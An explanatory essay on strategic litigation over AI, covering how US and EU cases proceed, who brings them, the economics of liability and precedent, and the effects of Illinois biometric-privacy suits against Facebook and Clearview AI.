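# Strategic litigation and the norms of AI deployment

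## What is strategic litigation, and who brings it over AI?

Strategic litigation is the use of lawsuits to change law or practice beyond the dispute between the parties. The person who sues may want money or an apology, but the lawyers or organisations behind the case also want a ruling, a settlement or a public record that will change how others behave. American civil rights lawyers used strategic litigation against school segregation and won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. In Australia, Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders used it to win legal recognition of Indigenous land rights in 1992.

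Over the past decade, plaintiffs have used strategic litigation against companies and governments that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). They have sued over face scans, personal data, copied books, automated welfare decisions and chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, and have mostly had to rely on laws older than the products. People disagree about how far these suits have changed deployment norms, the settled practices for building, selling and using AI. They also disagree about how well courts can deal with harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

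In an especially ambitious case from November 2026, four US nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop developing or deploying new models. The order would not award the nonprofits any money. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, names the four as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public.

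Scholars have not agreed on a definition of strategic litigation, and many cases are hard to classify. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, use a definition from the legal scholars Ramsden and Gledhill that is based mainly on aims. Under it, strategic litigants seek long-term effects beyond the claimant's own complaint, can have many purposes, pursue goals both inside and outside the courtroom, and may use a tribunal or an international body. The *AI and Digital Infrastructure Hub*, a programme of the Digital Freedom Fund, a European litigation funder, instead defines strategic litigation by whether its impact extends beyond the parties. Almost any important case would meet that test. It is more useful to call a suit strategic only if somebody brings it, or shapes it along the way, to change law or practice.

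Many suits change practice unintentionally. An author who sues a company for copying a book may want only to be paid, but if the payment is large enough, other companies will think about where they get their books. Planned and unplanned cases are both evidence of what litigation does, since a company's lawyers respond to the likely cost of a claim and have little reason to care about the claimant's motives. The distinction matters when asking whether advocates can produce such changes on purpose.

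### How a case moves through the courts

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened, which laws the defendant broke and what the court should do about it. The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss. The judge then takes the plaintiff's facts as true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Surviving the motion doesn't prove the plaintiff's facts, but it matters for AI because the open question is often whether an old law applies to the new product at all. A federal judge in Florida faced that question in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot. The judge let claims of negligence and failure to warn go forward and hesitated to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026, in *AI Regulation Report*).

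The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and give testimony. Outsiders may have no other way to see a company's internal safety tests or the contents of its training data. The cost and embarrassment of discovery also push defendants to settle.

If the plaintiff wants to sue on behalf of many people, the judge must certify the class, which means deciding that the claims are alike enough for one case to resolve them all. Certification can make a modest claim large enough to ruin the defendant. The class-action firm Edelson (2026) lists among its cases the first certified copyright class action against an AI company, which ended in a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic. Members of such a class can usually opt out and sue separately. Six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, opted out and sued Anthropic and five other AI companies, according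 to Publishers Weekly's *Authors file new lawsuit against AI companies seeking more money*.

Either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, when the facts that matter are not in dispute. OpenAI won one in Georgia in 2025 after a public figure, Mark Walters, sued over false statements by ChatGPT. According to Chelle and Ahmad, the judge held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers, and found no negligence or malice.

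Most civil cases settle before trial. A settlement can include promises to change a product as well as money, but it leaves no ruling for later plaintiffs to use, and the parties can keep its terms secret. *AI meets the gavel*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that one of the leading wrongful-death cases over generative AI settled on undisclosed terms. The *Garcia* parties also agreed to settle, so no higher court will use their case to decide whether a chatbot's words count as speech.

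Plaintiffs who want conduct to change ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary one while the case continues. A trial judge's decision binds only the parties, though other judges may find it persuasive. The loser can appeal a final ruling, and a published appeal ruling sets a precedent that lower courts in the same territory must follow.

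Europe has another route, which is often cheaper for cases about personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, anyone can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces it. If the company has its main European base in another member state, the authority there normally leads the investigation. Many American firms have their base in Ireland, so many complaints about them end up there. The authority can fine the company or order it to stop using the data. Either side can then challenge the decision in a national court, and a person can also sue the company there directly. If a national court is unsure what EU law means, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, and a court of last resort generally must. The Court of Justice interprets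 the law and sends the case back, but courts in all the member states follow its interpretation. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook in 2013. Two years later, the Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which thousands of companies sent Europeans' data to the United States.

### Who sues, and what they want

Schrems went on to found noyb, a Vienna nonprofit that files GDPR complaints in many countries. The nearest American counterparts are the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has brought test cases for a century, and Tech Justice Law, which calls itself a strategic litigation and advocacy organisation. Such groups want a ruling or a redesign that will also protect people outside the case, but US courts generally require an injured plaintiff, so the groups work through injured clients. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling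 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, with partner firms, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before it added four more in a single day in October 2026. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, has helped to launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google in the hope of setting precedents, according to its *Policy in Action*.

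Class-action firms are paid a share of what they recover and typically earn nothing if they lose. This makes them willing to sue very large companies, but it also leads them to prefer claims with predictable payouts, especially those with statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that the defendant owes for each violation without proof of financial loss. Someone whose harm is real but hard to value in money may not find a firm to take the case.

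Rights holders, such as authors, record labels and newspapers, want payment and some say over how their work is used in future. Columbia Journalism Review describes a suit in which news publishers seek more than $10 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. Rights holders' interest is mostly commercial, and a good licence would satisfy many of them even if AI companies changed nothing else.

Injured people and their families often ask for more than compensation. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing over sexually abusive images, which users allegedly made with AI tools including the chatbot Grok, want stronger guardrails against them as well as damages. But a family that needs money, or an end to the ordeal, may have good reason to accept a private settlement that doesn't help other families.

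State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, sue on the public's behalf. They need no class certification and can seek penalties unavailable to private plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, according to Bernard and Hendrix. This is a classic consumer-protection complaint. The eight states want penalties and, less typically for such a complaint, an order that would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports.

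The categories overlap. Copyhype (2026) reports that nearly 400 local newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft through a firm that a former attorney general of New Jersey set up this year. Edelson represents both bereaved families and classes of consumers.

### How litigators choose their cases

The closest look at how such lawyers think is an Australian study by Fraser and Stardust, who interviewed twenty people with experience of public interest litigation, technology law or policy, among them barristers, solicitors, policy advisers, academics and consumer advocates. They recruited through their own professional networks and participants' suggestions, interviewed each person for about an hour and sorted the answers by theme. The study is good evidence of what practitioners believe works, but it cannot show how often those approaches succeed. Because recruitment began with the researchers'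 own contacts, the sample probably leans towards people who favour strategic litigation. Even so, participants disagreed about it, with litigators the keenest and some of the academics objecting that a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

The study's title names three approaches, and a single lawyer may use them all. "Retrofitting" means fitting an old legal claim to a new kind of harm because no better claim exists. The term comes from Min Guo, a barrister who acted for the plaintiffs in the class action over Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated welfare-debt scheme. When the government took phones from immigration detainees, one litigator had no human right to invoke and argued from property law instead. Another, Michael Rivette, spent 14 years extending the old action for breach of confidence, case by case, until it covered invasions of privacy that caused only distress. The nonprofits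 now suing five AI developers for public nuisance are also retrofitting, on a much larger scale.

The pragmatists focus on money and the chances of winning. They prefer claims that can win damages, because damages attract firms and funders. Several particularly like negligence, because it has adapted to new technologies before and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what the defendant intended. They also use what the study calls "bolt-ons". A lawyer may add an untested claim of wider public importance to a conventional one, or an outside group may raise the public interest in an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party. Human rights and technology groups filed such a brief in June 2026 in Anthropic's suit against the US Department of War. The *Human Rights and Tech Organizations Amicus Brief Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) sets out the dangers of military AI.

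The activists see a lawsuit as one part of a campaign, in which even a defeat can be useful. The solicitor Lizzie O'Shea described the case of the Fertility Control Clinic, an abortion provider in Melbourne, which sued the city council for failing to stop the harassment of patients and staff outside. The clinic lost, but after the ruling politicians could no longer use the excuse that the council was already responsible when they refused to create protected zones around clinics.

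The participants also described the limits of strategic litigation. Australian courts deal far better with a concrete injury to one person than with harm spread thinly over many, and discrimination law is built around bigoted individuals, so it fits biased algorithms poorly. A defendant can also avoid a judgment by buying off one claimant after another, which, according to the administrative law scholar Terry Carney, helped delay effective litigation over Robodebt. Costs are another obstacle, because in Australia the loser may have to pay the winner's lawyers, and in a class action only the lead plaintiff bears that risk. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, which helps explain why so much AI litigation is American.

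### How many suits there are

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI lawsuits, and the existing counts measure different things. The most careful one covers copyright and comes from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Its *Latest U.S. Map of All Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026) shows 85 US suits on 25 February 2026, and its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) shows 138 on 29 August. Some of that growth is duplication, since the blog's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) counts every case filed, even if a court later merges it with others.

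Broader counts of AI lawsuits are less precise. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) reports 426 AI suits of all kinds by the end of June 2026, 73 of them from the first half of that year. The consultancy's figures for earlier years, published by Ocean Tomo, are 62 new suits in 2024 and 84 in 2025. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) summarises a count of US federal district courts alone, with 22 suits in 2024 and 94 in 2025. OpenAI is a defendant in 71 of the 168 cases in that count overall. The federal figure for 2025 is higher than J.S. Held's figure for all suits, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of an AI case, but both show filings rising.

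The largest figure comes from *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025), which collected 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions in which AI played a direct or significant part, including rulings by regulators and tribunals as well as courts. Of these, 92 concern the legal profession, such as a Brazilian lawyer's petition that cited 43 precedents a chatbot had invented. Another 56 concern intellectual property, and 49 concern the use of AI in public administration. *Beyond Regulation* classifies the cases by place, court, issue and year, but not by what the plaintiff hoped to achieve, so its data can't be used to estimate what share of AI litigation is strategic. A filing is also not always a separate dispute. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, but a tracker that counts filings would record eight cases.

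## How does a lawsuit change what a company does?

Most civil cases settle, so companies that change because of lawsuits are seldom obeying a judge. A company may redesign a product because it fears paying damages, because it promised to in a settlement, or because its insurer or a legislature reacted to somebody else's case. Each of these works only under certain conditions, which are often missing.

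### The expected cost of liability

Economists usually assume that a company compares the cost of a precaution with the money it would save. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. Without care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the expected loss to 10, so it is worth taking. High care costs another 3 but cuts the expected loss by only 2 more, to 8, so it isn't worth the extra cost. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will therefore choose moderate care, and one that never has to pay will take no care.

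When many people have the same claim, a rough formula for the company's exposure is:

expected liability = (chance of losing × people harmed × damages for each) + legal costs

A company takes a precaution if it costs less than the resulting reduction in expected liability. Suppose that an app has mishandled the data of 500,000 users and that its maker has a 30% chance of losing a class action. If a statute fixes damages at $1,000 per user, the expected damages are $150 million. If each user must instead prove a loss, and the typical loss is $5, the expected damages are $0.75 million. A redesign that cost $10 million and cut the chance of losing to 10% would save $100 million in the first case and $0.5 million in the second, so the company would pay for it only in the first. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) puts companies in the first case, with damages that start at $1,000.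 In the second case there might not even be a lawsuit, since a law firm that took a third of the damages could expect only about $250,000 for what might be years of work.

The formula fails if injured people don't sue. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) reports that only 2–3% of patients harmed by negligent medical errors file a claim, and about half of those receive money. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should award more than the harm when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If one victim in four sues, for example, damages have to be four times the harm for the company to pay for all the harm it caused. Statutory damages can have the same effect, though legislators rarely set them by this calculation.

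The evidence that liability deters people in practice is thin. Van Rooij and Brownlee gathered reviews of research on seven areas of tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and found clear evidence of deterrence in only one, the liability of company directors to shareholders. Directors took more risks when insurance protected them from such suits. Results in the other areas conflicted. For example, where no-fault insurance replaced drivers' liability, six studies found 2% to 15% more fatal accidents and five found no effect. Most of the studies measured what happens when liability falls. The reviews covered only two studies of dangerous products, probably the closest match to AI, and both are old. Lawsuits may still deter, but a large settlement alone is not evidence that anyone has become more careful.

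### Injunctions and settlement terms

An injunction leaves the company less room for such calculations, because a company that disobeys is in contempt of court and can face fines that grow until it complies. An injunction works only if the judge has the power to order the change and describes it precisely enough for somebody to check. Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?*, reviews research on court orders against governments and concludes that firm deadlines and continued monitoring are often important. The same probably applies to companies. An outside expert can check whether a company has deleted a particular database, but an order to make a chatbot safe for children is hard to enforce until somebody defines tests for it.

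A settlement can go further than an injunction, because the parties can agree to changes that a judge has no power to order. However, it binds only those who sign it, often for only a few years, so competitors can carry on as before. Galanter (1974), in *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead*, uses the word "penetration" for how far a legal rule reaches everyday practice, and points out that it depends partly on the parties' money and attention. A family that has settled with a chatbot company is unlikely to spend years checking whether the company complies.

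### Documents exposed in discovery

When US states sued tobacco companies in the 1990s, discovery brought out millions of pages of internal documents, including evidence that the companies had long known that smoking was addictive and caused disease. The 1998 settlements required the companies to open those records to the public, and researchers and later plaintiffs have used them since. In an AI case, discovery might bring out internal safety tests or messages about whether to delay a release.

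If a lawsuit is dismissed or settled early, most of the company's internal documents stay private. Even if the case goes further, the public may see little, because US judges routinely let the parties mark documents as confidential. A company that expects lawsuits may also run fewer safety tests, or avoid writing down the results, so that plaintiffs have less to find in discovery.

### Precedent and the choice of cases

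A precedent can change the behaviour of companies that nobody has sued, but a defendant can often prevent one by settling. In an influential theory built on this point, Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as a person injured in an accident, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company, which expect many similar cases. A one-shotter cares about the result of the current case and will readily give up a good precedent for money. A repeat player can afford to lose money on one case to get a better rule for the next hundred, so it settles the cases likely to produce unfavourable rules and fights the others. Over time, the body of precedent comes to favour repeat players, even if every judge is impartial.

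Galanter's example comes from a study of disputes between American carmakers and their dealers. The carmakers could spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted favourable interpretations of a new law that protected dealers. They settled when the facts favoured the dealer and fought when they didn't. Two early AI cases fit this pattern, although that is little evidence. OpenAI fought Mark Walters's weak claim to judgment, while the defendants in *Garcia* settled a stronger one.

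Researchers disagree about how much repeat playing matters. *The Two Motifs of “Why the Haves Come Out Ahead”* points to a large body of research in which repeat players do better, whereas *A Classic at 25* (1999) objects that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing causes their success. Much of the research compares organisations with individuals, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of wealth. Plaintiffs can also gain some of the advantages by using lawyers who bring many similar cases, as Tech Justice Law does against OpenAI. But the client decides whether to accept a settlement, and a lawyer can't refuse a good offer for the sake of future plaintiffs.

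*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models the choice of cases mathematically. A high court decides each case by a fixed rule, *f\**. Lower courts see only the high court's past decisions and infer their own rule, *f*, from them. A litigator knows *f\** and how the lower courts learn, and wants them to follow a third rule, *g*. The litigator picks cases for the high court so that *f* and *g* disagree on as few future cases as possible.

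In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line from 0, the strongest claims, to 1, the weakest, and a lower court copies the decision in the nearest precedent. Suppose the high court finds for the plaintiff only below 0.2, but the litigator wants lower courts to do so up to 0.4. There are no precedents yet, and lower courts find for every plaintiff. The litigator can win a case at 0.1 and lose one at 0.7. The midpoint is 0.4, so lower courts will now find for plaintiffs up to 0.4, even though the high court would have rejected the claims between 0.2 and 0.4.

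The order and choice of cases matter a great deal. If the litigator had started with a losing case at 0.5, the lower courts' rule would at first have moved closer to the goal, but because the high court rejects everything above 0.2, no later victory could push the boundary beyond 0.35. Dutz and colleagues show that picking the most helpful case at each step can do permanent damage in this way, and that even picking the best pair may fail. Sometimes any one case alone would make matters worse, but several together would achieve the goal.

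A litigator can also benefit from bringing a case that is certain to lose. Suppose the litigator wants plaintiffs to lose in 90% of cases and win in the other 10%, the high court takes the opposite view of every case, and lower courts currently find for all plaintiffs. If the litigator brings a case from the 10%, the high court will rule against the plaintiff. Lower courts will then start to reject every claim, which is the outcome the litigator wants in 90% of cases.

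In a second version, cases have many features, and lower courts separate winning from losing cases with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest precedents on either side. If the litigator can bring any imaginable case, two are enough to produce any achievable boundary. A boundary is unachievable mainly when it points too far away from the high court's own rule or when existing precedents contradict it. If some old precedents conflict with the high court's present view, so that the litigator must first get them overturned, the litigator needs at most 2*d* + 1 cases, where *d* is the number of features.

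Dutz and colleagues say that the model is highly stylised and that we may learn nothing from it about real US courts. Real litigators don't know exactly how judges will rule, and real judges give reasons that lower courts can follow. The model also has only one active litigator. This is a serious limitation for AI copyright, where dozens of plaintiffs are suing at once and any of them could produce a precedent like the bad one at 0.5.

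### Legislatures, insurers and investors

A lawsuit can lead to a new law even if the plaintiff loses, as in the Melbourne abortion clinic's case. Van Rooij and Brownlee mention signs that environmental suits prompted legislation or regulation, but the research is from 1992 or earlier. Legislators have to sympathise with the plaintiffs for this to happen, and they may side with the defendants instead. After dozens of American cities sued gunmakers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that shields the industry from most such suits.

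Insurers can turn the risk of being sued into a regular expense. If a company pays less for cover when it tests its products properly, it has a reason to test them even if no one ever sues. This works only if insurers check what their customers do. The research on directors' insurance is discouraging, since van Rooij and Brownlee report that insurers seem to charge riskier companies more but don't monitor their conduct.

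Many insurers seem to be trying to limit their cover for AI. In July, more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and a category that includes libel and invasion of privacy. At the time nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the exclusions, and some may prefer to charge more for the risk. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. An exclusion leaves the company to bear the whole loss, which should make a rich company more careful. It may have little effect on a judgment-proof company, which couldn't pay the full damages anyway.

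Investors learn about these risks when a company sells shares. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also discloses that insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement. Such warnings change a company's conduct only if investors respond by paying less for the shares or demanding precautions, and investors who expect enormous profits may do neither.

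### Can courts change society on their own?

The best-known sceptic is the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. *The Hollow Hope*, first published in 1991, argues that US courts can rarely produce significant social reform because constitutional rights are limited, judges depend on the other branches of government, and courts have few tools to carry out their decisions. As Dixon summarises the argument, a ruling takes effect if others reward compliance or punish defiance, if the market can put it into practice, or if it helps officials who already want to act justify doing so. Rosenberg's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*. Ten years after the ruling, school segregation in the South had hardly changed, and in his account it fell only when Congress and the executive branch stepped in.

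Critics reply that Rosenberg expects too much. Dixon cites Mark Tushnet, who thinks Rosenberg looks for results too soon, and Malcolm Feeley, who thinks change can be important even if it disappoints the people who sued. Michael McCann argues that cases can raise awareness and help movements organise. The blog post *Not So Hollow Hope* (2007) adds that most serious legal movements use courts alongside other methods, so it makes little sense to judge litigation on its own.

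Rosenberg, in *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, answers that full success is a fair standard because it was the litigators' own goal. When he began his book he expected large indirect effects, but he found little evidence of them. He accepts that focusing on the Supreme Court misses a good deal, but worries that small case studies of movements are hard to generalise from. His most practical objection is that lawsuits take money and people away from political campaigns.

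Much AI litigation falls outside Rosenberg's thesis, which concerns nationwide reforms that extend basic rights and goods to people who lack them. He concedes that suits over asbestos, cars and tobacco changed what Americans could buy and how safe it was. A suit over a chatbot's design is more like those than like *Brown*. His conditions are still useful. The market can help enforce a ruling that AI companies must pay for books, because publishers want to sell licences, but it can't help enforce one that requires a company to give up a profitable product.

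### When to credit a lawsuit with a change

Companies change their products all the time, and a change that follows a lawsuit may have other causes. Three tests help to decide how much credit the lawsuit deserves:

1. Did practice change, or only the company's written policy?
2. Did it change most where the suit reached, such as at the company sued or in the state whose law applied?
3. Could something else explain the change, such as a new law, bad publicity, cheaper technology or a trend that had already begun?

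Rosenberg's data on *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion, show how the tests work. Legal abortions increased after the ruling, but they remained much rarer in conservative states, where it should have mattered most. The increase had also begun two or three years before the ruling, and there were already nearly 600,000 legal abortions in 1972. Rosenberg concludes that *Roe* had a real but limited effect. Kim Lane Scheppele, another of the critics Dixon cites, objects that nobody can know whether the trend would have continued without the ruling.

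The second test can also miss real effects. If one company's settlement scares its competitors into changing as much as it does, comparing them will show no difference. In such cases it helps to look at when the changes happened and whether companies in places with different laws kept their old practices.

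## What did lawsuits under Illinois's biometric privacy law change?

Illinois is a good place to look for the effects of lawsuits because its biometric privacy law, BIPA, lets ordinary people sue over the misuse of their fingerprints, voices and faces. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but leave enforcement to their attorneys general. If private lawsuits change what companies do, we would expect companies either to treat people in Illinois differently or to have changed their practices everywhere once Illinois plaintiffs began to win, and they have done some of both.

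### Duties, damages and the right to sue

The legislature passed BIPA after several large companies had chosen Chicago to test new uses of biometrics, such as finger scans in grocery shops and school cafeterias. The main worry that legislators recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) was that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. The law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. It doesn't cover photographs as such. A company that collects biometric data must:

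- publish a schedule for destroying the data, at the latest three years after its last contact with the person
- tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release before it starts
- never sell the data or otherwise profit from it
- share it only with consent or in a few other situations, such as under a warrant
- protect it with reasonable care.

BIPA exempts government agencies and their contractors, many financial firms, and data from health care. An employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. A company can therefore comply with most of BIPA, apart from the ban on selling biometric data, by doing some paperwork.

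The law relies on private lawsuits, not an agency, to enforce these duties. Any "aggrieved" person can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or for the actual loss if that is greater. A losing defendant also pays the plaintiff's legal fees, and a judge can issue an injunction.

For ten years it was unclear who counted as "aggrieved" under the Act. The theme park company Six Flags took the fingerprint of Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son for a season pass, and she sued on his behalf without alleging that anyone had stolen or misused it. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that she didn't need to allege such harm. As Akin Gump's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) explains, a violation of someone's rights under the Act is enough to support a claim for damages or an injunction. The court reasoned that the threat of liability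 should make companies comply before they cause harm that nobody can undo. The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups joined an amicus brief in the case, according to a lawyer who worked on the brief and wrote about the case for Public Citizen. Balch & Bingham's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Actual Harm Unnecessary for Standing* (2019) noted that the ruling could affect hundreds of similar pending cases.

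### The Facebook settlement

The biggest of those cases was against Facebook. Illinois users sued in 2015 over Tag Suggestions, a feature that turned each face into a string of numbers called a template, looked for matches in newly uploaded photos and proposed names. Facebook disliked the idea of written consent. Its *Hard Questions* (2017) compared face recognition to early portable cameras and pointed out that regulators had never required a consent form before someone appeared in a photo.

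Facebook argued unsuccessfully that its users had not suffered the real injury needed to sue in federal court, and that California law applied instead of BIPA. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that making a face template without consent invades a concrete privacy interest, and allowed the class action to continue. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, and the parties settled days before a conference to set the trial date.

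Judge James Donato refused to approve Facebook's first settlement, worth $550 million. He thought it discounted the statutory damages too heavily, and he doubted that the promised changes in conduct would require much of the company. According to *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), Facebook then raised its payment to $650 million and promised to turn face recognition off for all users who had not opted in. It also agreed to delete class members' face templates unless they gave express consent after a separate explanation. A product manager said under oath that the new default would apply worldwide.

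About 6.9 million people were eligible for the Facebook settlement. At $1,000 each, they could have claimed at least $6.9 billion, and Facebook paid about 9% of that. Around 22% of those eligible filed claims, compared with 4–9% in a typical consumer class action, and each claimant received at least $345. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the fund.

In November 2021, nine months after Donato approved the deal, Facebook went much further and said it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021). The company said it was acting because it had to weigh the technology's uses against growing concerns in society, and it complained that regulators had not yet provided clear rules.

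The lawsuit deserves much, but not all, of the credit for the opt-in default and the deletion of class members' templates, which were both terms of the settlement. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of personal data and restricted its use of face recognition. That September, less than a month after *Patel*, Facebook began to offer many users a new setting. Facebook (2019) told them that face recognition would stay off if they did nothing. JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021) attributes this change to both the lawsuit and other privacy concerns. People who already had the setting received no notice, however, so the settlement went further than this change.

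The complete shutdown is harder to attribute to the lawsuit. The settlement would have let Facebook keep scanning the faces of users who consented. *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face* points out that Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had already retreated from face recognition. The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* notes that the announcement came soon after damaging leaks of internal documents and the company's change of name to Meta. The privacy group EPIC had also campaigned against the system for a decade. Facebook had just paid $650 million over users in one state, so it presumably considered the risk of another lawsuit. But because it closed the system everywhere at once, there is no unaffected region to compare with Illinois.

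Meta never abandoned face recognition. Meta's *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021) described a move from broad identification to narrower uses, such as verifying people's identities. In October 2024 Meta began testing the technology again, to catch scam adverts that misuse celebrities' faces and to let users back into locked accounts with a video selfie. It planned to extend the test to most of the world, but not at first to Illinois, Texas, the European Union, Britain or South Korea. By 2024 Meta evidently gave more weight to the laws of particular places than to society's general concerns.

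### Clearview AI and its customers

Unlike Facebook, Clearview AI had no relationship with the people whose faces it scanned. The American start-up has copied more than 60 billion images from social media, news sites and other public pages, according to the National Law Review. A customer who uploads a photo of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person and links to where they appeared. The *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and lawsuits soon followed.

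The ACLU brought one of the lawsuits against Clearview in an Illinois state court, on behalf of groups that included survivors of domestic violence and undocumented immigrants. It sought an injunction rather than damages. Under the May 2022 settlement, Clearview may not give private parties anywhere in the country access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. In practice it can't comply, because it would need written releases from billions of strangers. Clearview also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and to stop selling to the state's police and agencies for five years.

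Clearview's customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. Since the ACLU settlement at the latest, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. Litigation is the most likely cause of the change, since Clearview first promised in May 2020 to drop its private customers, while it was trying to persuade a judge in another BIPA case that an injunction was unnecessary. But Clearview kept its database and its main market, government agencies. BIPA exempts those agencies, so the ACLU had little leverage over sales to police forces in the rest of the country.

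The class actions against Clearview ran into a different problem, because the company was worth far less than the damages it might owe. If even a million Illinois residents had valid claims, the damages would come to at least $1 billion, and Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024. A retired judge who mediated the talks thought it couldn't pay even tens of millions. So the class lawyers negotiated for a share of the company. If Clearview went public or was sold, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, which was about $52 million at the January 2024 valuation. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business in the settlement.

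Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes settlement," describing it as a way to recover something from companies that are functionally judgment-proof. It also turns victims into shareholders. Two class members, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that people would be paid only if the practice they had sued over continued and grew. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them on appeal (Biometric Update, *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*). The states thought any deal without an injunction should at least let everyone in the country opt out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025).

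In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement, but for a narrower reason. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, yet nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. The judges also called it a potential red flag that all eight original class representatives had refused the deal and that the lead lawyers had then replaced them. They saw nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or leaving out an injunction. Only the Illinois residents had BIPA claims, the ACLU had already won much of what an injunction could offer them, and a trial might have bankrupted Clearview before it paid anyone. The case has gone back to the trial court, where the parties can negotiate again.

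The Seventh Circuit also mentions that Clearview extended its opt-out to California and Virginia when new privacy laws there required it. The company has not done so in New York, which had no such law in force.

### One violation or thousands?

BIPA sets damages "for each violation", but for years it was unclear how this applied to a worker who scans a finger at the start and end of every shift. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

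An employer that scans each of its 1,000 workers 500 times a year without consent forms would owe $500 million for one year at $1,000 per scan, or $1 million at $1,000 per person. BIPA has a five-year limitation period, and five years of scans would cost $2.5 billion. The per-person total would still be $1 million if the same people worked there throughout.

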